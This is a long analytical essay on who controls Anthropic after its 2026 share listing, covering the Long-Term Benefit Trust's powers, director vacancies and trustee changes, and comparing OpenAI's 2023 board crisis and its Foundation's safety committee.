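The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can fill all three seats by themselves. Members of the public who bought shares in November cannot elect any of them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

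The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. By Lichtenberg's account, each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares. Since 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company, the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave Class F's 50.1% of the vote unchanged. Management may also control the votes of some donated shares, since Rijo found two agreements under which charities irrevocably give their shares' votes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

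Big technology companies' shares do not give them control of Anthropic. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. They still have contractual rights as suppliers and lenders, for instance over when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used such rights to put pressure on the company.

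Four of the seven founders can direct 50.1% of the vote if they agree on how to cast the Class F votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally split the same way as the Class A votes. The number of founders needed for a majority falls as founders leave, so if only three remained, two could direct the Class F votes. Class F disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

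### The seat that needs a second approval

Anthropic chose its words carefully in the S-1 when it wrote that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its four directors. One of them is a "designated" director, and a different rule applies to that seat. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a report by TechCrunch, describes how it works:

1. The trust names someone as its designated director, or tries to remove the current one without alleging misconduct.
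2. The nominating committee of Anthropic's board can approve this or refuse.
3. If it refuses, it can send the decision to a vote of the company's employees.

The trust's majority on the seven-seat board depends on the designated director's seat. The trustees can freely fill only three seats, as many as the founders do. In a serious dispute, the designated director has the deciding vote.

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in all four of their directors because the four keep siding with management. They can replace three at once. They can't call the fourth director's votes misconduct, so the committee can refuse the removal and ask the employees. If the employees support the director, management wins by four votes to three, because that director and the three elected by the founders outvote the three new members who agree with the trustees.

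A vacancy would be little better for the trustees. If the committee refused a nominee and the employees agreed, the seat could stay empty, leaving the board split three to three. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, the founders would only need the employees to keep rejecting the trust's candidates, not to accept one of the founders' own.

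One of the trust's four seats was empty in October 2026, so the trustees lacked a working majority when Anthropic filed to go public.

The nominating committee is not neutral either. Its members include Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a story from Reuters. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have independent directors on this committee, but exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that power, and the exemption allows a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's choice.

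There is a reasonable case for asking employees, because they know the company better than any outsider, many joined because of its mission, and a vote of the whole staff is harder to manipulate than a committee. They would also notice if the trustees tried to install someone incompetent. But Anthropic hires them, pays them and gives them stock, so in a dispute over the company's authority they would be judging their employer's case and to some extent their own. They can also lose their vote, since Rijo reports that Class E stock vanishes if its holder goes to work for a rival. Stokel-Walker recalls that when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, the employees revolted in his favour. Anthropic's founders can probably expect much loyalty too.

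### Can the trust block a decision?

Press accounts disagree about how much power the trust has over company decisions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, reports that the trust can stop them. Popular AI reports that Anthropic's S-1 explicitly gives the trust and its trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

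Anthropic's own documents support Popular AI's account. According to the S-1, Class T stock carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, so the trustees could not vote down a merger. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, describes the stock in the same terms. The 2023 design included "protective provisions", but these only entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, whereas the phrase often refers to an investor's right to veto them.

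So the trust can't stop a decision directly. It can warn the directors it elected, and replace them if they go ahead. That may be what Bilanz meant, and the threat can be effective. A majority owner of an ordinary company seldom votes on its plans either, yet managers pay attention to what the owner wants. The Novo Nordisk Foundation got what it wanted by replacing directors, but it held most of the votes and nobody could refuse its candidates. The trust has no general voting rights and can freely choose directors for only three seats.

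The trust and the founders can block each other on very large decisions. A Delaware company normally needs approval from both its board and its stockholders for a merger, so either the trust's four directors or the founders could stop a sale of Anthropic by voting against it. But management can change Claude's values without a vote by the board or the stockholders.

### From a trustee to Claude

The trustees are several steps away from the model. They choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives and their staff decide what goes into Claude's constitution and how to train Claude to follow it.

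Suppose management deleted the passage in the constitution that tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. A majority of the trustees thinks this is a mistake. They could respond in this order:

1. They ask management for its reasons and give their advice, which management may ignore.
2. They ask the directors they elected to intervene. These directors must use their own judgment about what is good for the company and its mission, so the trustees can persuade them but not instruct them.
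3. If persuasion fails, they replace those directors, subject to the special rule for the designated one.
4. The new majority orders the chief executive to restore the passage, or appoints a chief executive who will.
5. Staff rewrite the text and retrain the model.

This could take months, and Claude would be talking to the public the whole time. Replacing most of a board over one paragraph would also alarm staff, customers and investors, so the trustees would probably do it only for something they considered disastrous.

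Anthropic wanted some distance between the trustees and Claude. It said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trust to deal with "long-range issues" and extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks. On that view, the distance makes sense, because five part-time outsiders would be poor editors of a model's constitution. It makes less sense if the model's values drift slowly, because no single change would justify dismissing the board.

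### What the trustees have a right to know

Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. loops gives two examples from the October 2026 charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The notice need not be long. An earlier version of the charter allowed notice of five calendar days for a share transfer of that size, which left trustees very little time to meet, agree and replace directors.

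Both examples concern who owns the company or its technology, so neither would cover a decision to train Claude on different values. The trustees would see changes to the published constitution when everyone else did, unless someone at Anthropic told them sooner. They wouldn't automatically see changes to the private guidance or to the training.

Under the 2023 agreement, however, the trustees may request any information or resources that are "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This leaves Anthropic less room to refuse than Meta has with its Board. But as with the Board and cross-check, a trustee who had never heard of a particular training document would have no reason to request it.

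The trust's one share pays no dividends, so trustees who want their own technical staff must find the money elsewhere, and the 2023 agreement directs them to Anthropic for resources. Morley and colleagues present this access as a benefit, and it does help, but trustees who wanted to investigate the company would probably ask it to pay for the work.

### Who can go to court

Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. A purpose trust like Anthropic's has no beneficiaries, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement name people who can enforce it. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company's equity for long enough.

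Those are the people the trust is supposed to restrain. If the trustees pushed Anthropic to give up a profitable product, stockholders might well claim they had failed to balance profit against the mission. But the same stockholders would have little reason to complain, and the company would have none, if the trustees did nothing while the company abandoned its mission. The 2023 terms did not allow lawsuits by Claude's users, a public agency or anyone else who might complain that the trustees were too passive.

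The terms referred to equity instead of votes. If Anthropic kept that wording, Amazon and Google might be able to sue the trustees even though they cannot vote on directors. Their stakes are large, but a court would have to consider how long they had held them.

The trust should be much better able to enforce its rights against Anthropic than Meta's Board is to enforce its own against Meta, because the Board has only a statement of intent to rely on. In 2023 Anthropic said that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, and the trust is a stockholder. If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trustees had validly elected, a Delaware court would presumably hear the case.

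### Founders and employees against the trust

Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through their Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust.

The rule on the designated director largely supports that conclusion, even without any power to amend the trust. Founders and employees together can keep the trustees from completing a board majority that wants to confront management. They can block a candidate but can't put their own in the seat. Blocking would be enough in most disputes, because a board that does nothing leaves the company's existing leaders in charge.

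The listing also changed who could use a general stockholder override like the one Morley and colleagues described. Class A holders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so unless a separate vote by class applied, they could not reach a supermajority over the founders' objection. Morley and colleagues justified the failsafe in 2023 as a protection for investors, but since the listing it has mainly benefited the founders.

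Whether this weakens the trust depends on the danger being considered. If the danger is that investors will force Anthropic to cut corners for profit, founders who have pledged to give away most of their wealth may be safer holders of an override than investment funds, and their interests may well match the trustees'. But the founders would lose authority if someone else decided Claude's values, because several of them run the company that decides them now. An investor might not care whether Anthropic or a public agency wrote Claude's rules on political topics, as long as the product still sold.

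The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust will not end by itself. KSL reports that Anthropic nonetheless included provisions for what happens if Class T stock goes away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But they would interpret that purpose themselves, with no trustees to remove them if they did it badly.

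The founders' share is more likely to disappear first, because it depends on at least three particular people staying. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of directors, each serving a three-year term, so only about a third will come up for election in any year. Companies have long used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. It could also slow the trustees, unless they can still remove directors mid-term. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

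## What has the Long-Term Benefit Trust done with its powers?

The trustees have visibly used only one of their powers, electing directors. They put Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan on Anthropic's board, and probably Chris Liddell as well. They are not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed the company's management. They have also been slow to fill their seats, and in 2026 they lost their board majority 38 days after getting it.

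### The directors it elected

Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024 as the trust's first appointee. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, left the board at about the same time.

*Time* reported that month (quoted in a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*) that the trust could elect one of five directors and would gain a second seat in July and a third in November. The company's charter had set May 2027 as the latest date for the third seat, with an earlier date if Anthropic raised $6 billion before then. Fundraising therefore gave the trustees the right to elect a majority of the board about two and a half years early, but they took a long time to use it.

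The table matches seats to directors in the order they joined.

| Seat | When the trust could fill it | Director | Joined | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | By May 2024 | Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Unclear |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Probably Chris Liddell, a former White House official | February 2026 | 15 months |
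| Fourth | February 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis | April 2026 | 2 months |
| First again | May 2026 | None by October 7, 2026 | | At least 4 months |

Between July 2024 and early October 2026, the board seats the trust was entitled to fill added up to about 85 months of service, counting each seat separately. For about 32 of those months, or more than a third, the seat had no director chosen by the trust.

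Liddell is only a probable entry because Anthropic did not say who had chosen him when it announced his appointment; loops worked out which seats the other directors held and inferred that the trust had chosen him. Some commenters thought the trust's fourth director might instead be Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because they believed the trust had gained control of her seat in November 2024 and never replaced her. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic wrote that "Trust-appointed directors" now made up a majority of the board, and on this view Amodei was one of them. Liddell seems more likely, because loops's later account lists Amodei among the directors elected by ordinary stockholders, but neither announcement confirms who the fourth director was. The difference matters because a majority that depended on a co-founder's vote would have been little use in a dispute with the founders.

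Innocent reasons for delay could explain a gap of a few months, but they are less convincing for gaps of ten and fifteen months. A good candidate may need months to sell shares in a competitor or leave another post, and a board can work well with an empty seat. These reasons don't explain why the public had to learn from a magazine when each seat became available.

### Thirty-eight days with a majority

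Narasimhan's appointment on April 14, 2026 gave the board seven directors, four of them elected by the trust. Kreps resigned on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

Three out of six sounds like an even balance, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break ties under the charter then in force. If the two groups disagreed:

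- Before Kreps left, the trust's directors could win by four votes to three.
- After he left, a vote of three to three went the way the chief executive wanted.
- If the chief executive had a conflict, for instance in a vote on his own job, nobody could break the tie and a motion to replace him would presumably fail.

So the trust's directors needed to win over at least one of the other three to pass anything that management opposed. This assumes that directors vote in blocs, which they may rarely do, but a majority is most valuable when they do.

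The trustees could have fixed this by electing someone, but the seat was still empty on October 7, when loops urged them to "get on filling" it. On November 11, Anthropic's *Announcements* page showed no new director among its entries since the company filed to list its shares, so the seat may have stayed empty until the listing. It is also unclear whether the tie-break survived, because Anthropic adopted a new charter when it went public.

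Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on June 1, ten days after Kreps left, and spent the following months preparing the share structure that favours its founders. The trust's directors may have fully supported that plan, but if they didn't, they had no majority to stop it.

### From AI safety to economics and physics

Anthropic picked the first five trustees for their expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise, *Time* reported. Nine people have served so far:

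| Trustee | Field | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Global health | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | National security and technology | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research institute he ran |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety | 2023 | April 2024, for the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of her term |
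| Zach Robinson | Charity leadership | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of his term |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and foreign policy | January 2026 | August 2026, for a job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | |

Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The trust has rarely had all five trustees since Matheny left, and one seat was vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus in November 2026, according to Zinner. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, attributed that vacancy to Cuéllar's departure.

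The trust has had no specialist in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, since Christiano left. In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* had listed AI safety first among the fields of expertise intended for trustees. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noticed the gap in the summer of 2026, when Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke were the only trustees. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the risk of losing control of AI. As a partial exception, he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz reached a similar judgment after reading Anthropic's filing in October, calling the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

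Anthropic (2026) defended the trust's mix of members when Cuéllar joined, explaining that it reflected AI's effects on global health, international security and society as a whole. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism. Someone who has led a central bank knows a lot about how an institution earns and keeps public confidence, and an alignment researcher might not. But trustees without technical training have to rely on others to judge whether a test of a model's values is any good, and most of the people best placed to judge that work at Anthropic.

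Stubbs's scientific training should help him question evidence, though it isn't training in AI safety. He helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. He has also written about whether research done with AI can be reproduced.

He already had a small tie to Anthropic. As Harvard's senior adviser on AI for its main teaching faculty, he helped arrange access to several companies' models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He left that role less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment to the trust. Having represented a customer isn't a serious conflict of interest, and it could even make him more demanding. But it suggests that the trust finds its members among people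 who already deal with Anthropic, which might happen with any body that chooses its own members in consultation with the company.

### A trustee takes a job at Anthropic

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust on January 21, 2026, while he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He planned to leave Carnegie in July to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme at Stanford. On August 4 Anthropic instead named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and its relations with governments around the world. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported that he would answer to Daniela Amodei.

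In a little over six months, he went from helping choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's executives to working for one of those executives.

Cuéllar's move to Anthropic shows an important gap in the rules on trustees' independence. Trustees cannot hold a financial stake in the company, but they can still hope for a well-paid job there. Whatever the trust agreement requires about outside work, it did not make Cuéllar wait a year or two after leaving the trust before he joined Anthropic. Other trustees now know that a senior job is possible. Their position resembles that of the brokerage arbitrators who favoured firms to improve their chances of future work, although five prominent people with successful careers need such work less.

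The move does not show that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic, because outsiders don't know how he acted as a trustee or when he and the company first discussed the job. During his term the trust filled at least one seat and reached its majority, which is more than it did in most periods of that length. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to want him, because it was in a dispute with the Trump administration and he had worked for three presidential administrations. He gave up his place on the trust rather than hold both jobs.

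Matheny and Christiano also left because of other work, but their moves raise less concern because neither went to Anthropic, the company that the trust is supposed to hold to its mission. Matheny resigned to protect an outside institute's reputation, and Christiano went to a government body. One move to Anthropic in three years isn't a pattern, but a second would make the trust look like a route into the company's management.

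### What the trustees have said in public

Almost everything the trustees have said publicly about Anthropic appears in the company's appointment announcements. In April 2026 Shah said the trust's role is to choose directors who will ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" its commitments to stockholders and to its mission. When Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic described the trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to that mission.

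Departing trustees have praised Anthropic. Bahl said she was impressed by how seriously its leaders took safety, and Robinson was grateful that the company remained in the hands of people who cared deeply about its mission. Their praise may be sincere, but people rarely criticise a company in its own press release, so it is weak evidence of whether the trustees and management ever disagreed.

The trustees have had information they could use to support an objection. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised to share the results of its dangerous-capability tests with the trust. A designated staff member also had to report to the trust every quarter on how the company was carrying out the policy and point out any deficiencies. The public doesn't know what those reports contained or what the trustees did about them.

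### Why the silence is hard to interpret

When Meta's Oversight Board disagrees with Meta, it publishes a ruling. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no cases to decide and no duty to publish its views, so its disagreements with Anthropic would normally stay private. At least three explanations fit the lack of any public conflict:

- The trustees agree with management. They may well do, since Anthropic's leaders chose the first trustees and those trustees chose people they found suitable.
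- They disagree at times and get their way in private. A chief executive who knows that the trust can replace directors might drop a plan after one worried phone call.
- They disagree and give way. They may doubt that they could win, or think a fight would do more damage than the decision they dislike.

The silence does little to help choose between these explanations, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each explanation starts with a one-in-three chance of being right, and the chance of three years without a public clash is 95% if the trustees agree with management, 90% if they win arguments in private and 95% if they give way. After three years of silence, the explanations' chances of being right are 34%, 32% and 34%. Different numbers would give different results, but silence is informative only if one explanation makes it much less likely than the others do.

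The long vacancies are slightly more useful evidence. They are hard to reconcile with the second explanation, because trustees who were working hard to influence Anthropic would presumably have wanted all their votes. But the trustees might have had so much informal influence that votes seemed unimportant.

The trustees may also have accepted a limit on their own power at the time of the listing, when they were one director short. In October, loops described the old charter as giving the trust four seats and did not mention the second approval that one of them has needed since the listing. If that rule was new, the trustees probably had to consent to it, because Delaware law generally gives a class of stock a vote on changes that would harm its rights. They may have thought it a sensible safeguard or received something in return.

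Stronger evidence would be a trustee resigning and giving reasons, the trust removing a director, or Anthropic withdrawing an announced plan after the trustees objected. None of these has happened publicly. For now, the record gives little support to either the claim that the trust is a proven check on Anthropic or the claim that it is only for show.

### The critics, and what the 2026 filings answered

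Zach Stein-Perlman asked in his 2024 essay whether the trust was powerless. He argued that stockholders' apparent power to overrule the trust might stop trustees from acting against stockholders' wishes, even if it was never used. He also thought Anthropic's silence about the terms was a bad sign, because he couldn't see how publishing them would hurt the company much unless they were weak. He mainly objected to the secrecy, and didn't claim that the trust should have as much power as possible. He accepted that someone else might need to step in if it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

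Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told *Time* that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they would not count towards any supermajority needed to rewrite the trust's rules. Holders of one early series of stock had no votes either. This made it less likely that a large technology company could abolish the trust, but Israel did not say who could, which was what Stein-Perlman had asked.

A paper described by Fortune (2026) was more favourable, although it also noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. It rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but acknowledged that Anthropic had not solved the tension between mission and profit.

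The *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the trust's secrecy again in October 2026. In the version that Bilanz published on October 22, the newspaper described the trust as opaque, with enormous influence over Anthropic and rules that the company had not disclosed. Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later.

That publication met Stein-Perlman's main request, more than two years after he made it. The filings also partly answered his question about who holds the votes, by showing that outside investors can't outvote the founders. He had also asked Anthropic to say whether and when the trust had elected directors. The company has usually done this since, though not for Liddell. It was less careful with its public description of the trust. In mid-2026, Kingston found it odd that the page still described the trust's majority as a future event.

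No filing could show whether the trustees will use their powers when doing so is expensive. Legal scholars use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies with a social purpose to slide towards pursuing profit alone. In the interview *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard Law School professor who studies companies with unequal voting rights, discusses this problem and what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Part of Anthropic's answer is to have financially disinterested trustees, which removes one reason to drift because they have no shares to protect.

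In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, gave an example of how drift might affect a model's values. She observed that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become more cautious about dangerous questions, and asked whether the companies would rethink some of those limits as they faced competition from Chinese models that are likely to answer anything. She thinks the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

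If Anthropic did loosen Claude's limits for that reason, management could sincerely argue that a safety-minded company with no customers helps nobody. Trustees who disagreed would have to decide whether the change was serious enough to justify replacing directors. The trust has existed since 2023, but outsiders have not yet seen it make such a choice.

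## What happened when other companies' overseers used their powers?

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal right to do so, but it took him back four days later. An ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, could only give advice, yet the company shelved a product that the board's members objected to.

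### Four days at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole business. Its directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level ability across most work, benefits humanity. Investors had put in billions of dollars, most of it from Microsoft, but had no board seats and no say in who filled them.

OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as the board's chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

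Brockman resigned the same day. By Monday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it three days after voting for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

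The board kept its legal authority throughout, and no court overruled the directors. They gave way because the company was about to lose most of the people who made it worth controlling. Those employees had somewhere else to work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and anyone who left with them, as California Insider reported. He wanted to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would have endangered Microsoft's investment. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

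The lack of an explanation made the directors' position worse. They were asking staff to accept the loss of a popular leader, and possibly of a large payout, based on one vague sentence. Toner gave some reasons in a podcast interview the following year. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said they had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he heard about it. That fear was reasonable, but the secrecy also left them without allies when they announced their decision.

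More details came out in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder, over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Mira Murati, the former technology chief and first interim chief executive, testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former directors also criticised his honesty. Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk was not suing over Altman's dismissal, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board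 was right to dismiss him.

An earlier explanation might not have saved the board. Murati had concerns similar to the directors', but she still signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Some employees who believed every accusation would probably have preferred a company with Altman to no company.

### What the review found

After the settlement, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They had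 not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, the firm found.

The directors who commissioned this review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never released the full report, so the review has a milder form of the self-judging problem. Its finding about safety is also not clear-cut. If Toner is right that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes, then the board's loss of trust in him was partly a safety concern, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company.

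The episode is a better test of the power to dismiss a chief executive than of how overseers fare when they try to stop a dangerous model, which the directors weren't trying to do. Dismissing the chief executive is also the strongest power that the trustees of Anthropic's trust could hope to exercise through the directors they elect. In practice, this power depends on whether enough employees will keep working under the successor. An arbiter who ordered a handover of authority over AI values would also have to worry about employees leaving, particularly if they expected the order to reduce the value of their shares.

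### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent about a year reviewing its plans. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it through a special class of stock.

The Foundation also received about 26% of the company's ordinary equity, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. That share may since have shrunk. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that had opposed the reorganisation, calculated that the Foundation would own 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. A smaller share would not reduce the Foundation's control, because its right to appoint directors comes with the special stock. But the Foundation has a large financial stake to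 protect, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for the state's not objecting. It confirms the Foundation's power over the company's directors and contains several other terms on oversight:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
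- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and must receive any safety information that its board receives.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create most new kinds of stock with a vote on directors.

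The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority and 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Meta's statement of intent to its Oversight Board looks weak by comparison. OpenAI made its commitments to a public official who can sue and who, unlike a stockholder, has no shares to protect.

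Most of the committee's powers predate the memorandum. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing authority, according to Fortune (2025). But OpenAI can no longer weaken that authority quietly. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

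The terms still have two gaps. The Foundation's board may choose to give up the special stock, although the attorney general would probably get notice first. The meaning of "safety and security" is also unclear. The committee's right to approve the company's actions is in a contract that OpenAI has not published, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't said how it interprets the phrase. It surely covers decisions about how much a model may reveal about making pathogens, but probably not whether ChatGPT should give its own opinion on abortion, so much of OpenAI's authority over its models' values would be outside the committee's reach.

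### Nine people on both boards

At the start of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman but not Kolter, were also directors of the company it controls.

The attorneys general had anticipated the problem. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a condition that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, must not sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He became a non-voting observer on the company's board and joined the committee.

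Christiano, who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, has the technical knowledge that critics say the trust lacks. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded his own research centre. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will take no part in model evaluations or anything to do with OpenAI.

If nobody else joined or left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board. A majority of the Foundation's board is six. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to replace the company's directors for ignoring a serious danger, they would need four more votes, all from members of the board that had ignored it. To replace that whole board, those four would have to vote to remove themselves from it.

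In 2023 OpenAI's three outside directors needed to persuade only one insider to remove Sam Altman. The present arrangement makes a repeat much less likely, which the company's staff and investors presumably welcome. It also makes the Foundation's most important power hard to use against the people it is meant to check. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

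Not For Private Gain adds that six of the ten directors it examined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors appointed in July 2026 run banks that are OpenAI customers. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board would pass a narrow test of independence.

The overlap has some merit. Directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing, while a separate board of outsiders might know as little as the 2023 board did. The law also requires directors to put the mission first when they act for the Foundation. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to attend yearly training on their separate duties, though the company's chief compliance officer helps to give it.

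### Who decides whether OpenAI releases a model?

Neither the Foundation nor its committee makes the ordinary decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a decision to release a powerful model goes through three stages:

1. A group of senior staff, called the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards.
2. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. Stokel-Walker reports that the final decision belongs to the chief executive or someone he designates.
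3. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can step in to demand more safeguards or stop the release.

Altman therefore decides unless the committee objects. OpenAI (2024) listed him among the committee's four founding members in May 2024, when it could only make recommendations to the board. He left that September, when Kolter took over. Three of the committee's five members are apparently still directors of the company.

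Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models, and that its requests for more data had in practice delayed a model many other times. He said the company had not pushed back. Neither Meta's Board nor Anthropic's trust has a comparable public record of delaying a product.

Still, the testimony is weak evidence of what would happen in a real dispute. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If OpenAI complied without complaint, it may have done so because it respects the committee or because the delays were short enough that nobody minded. A stronger test of the committee's independence would be a long delay to an important model that Altman wanted to release.

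### Did the committee order the pauses of 2026?

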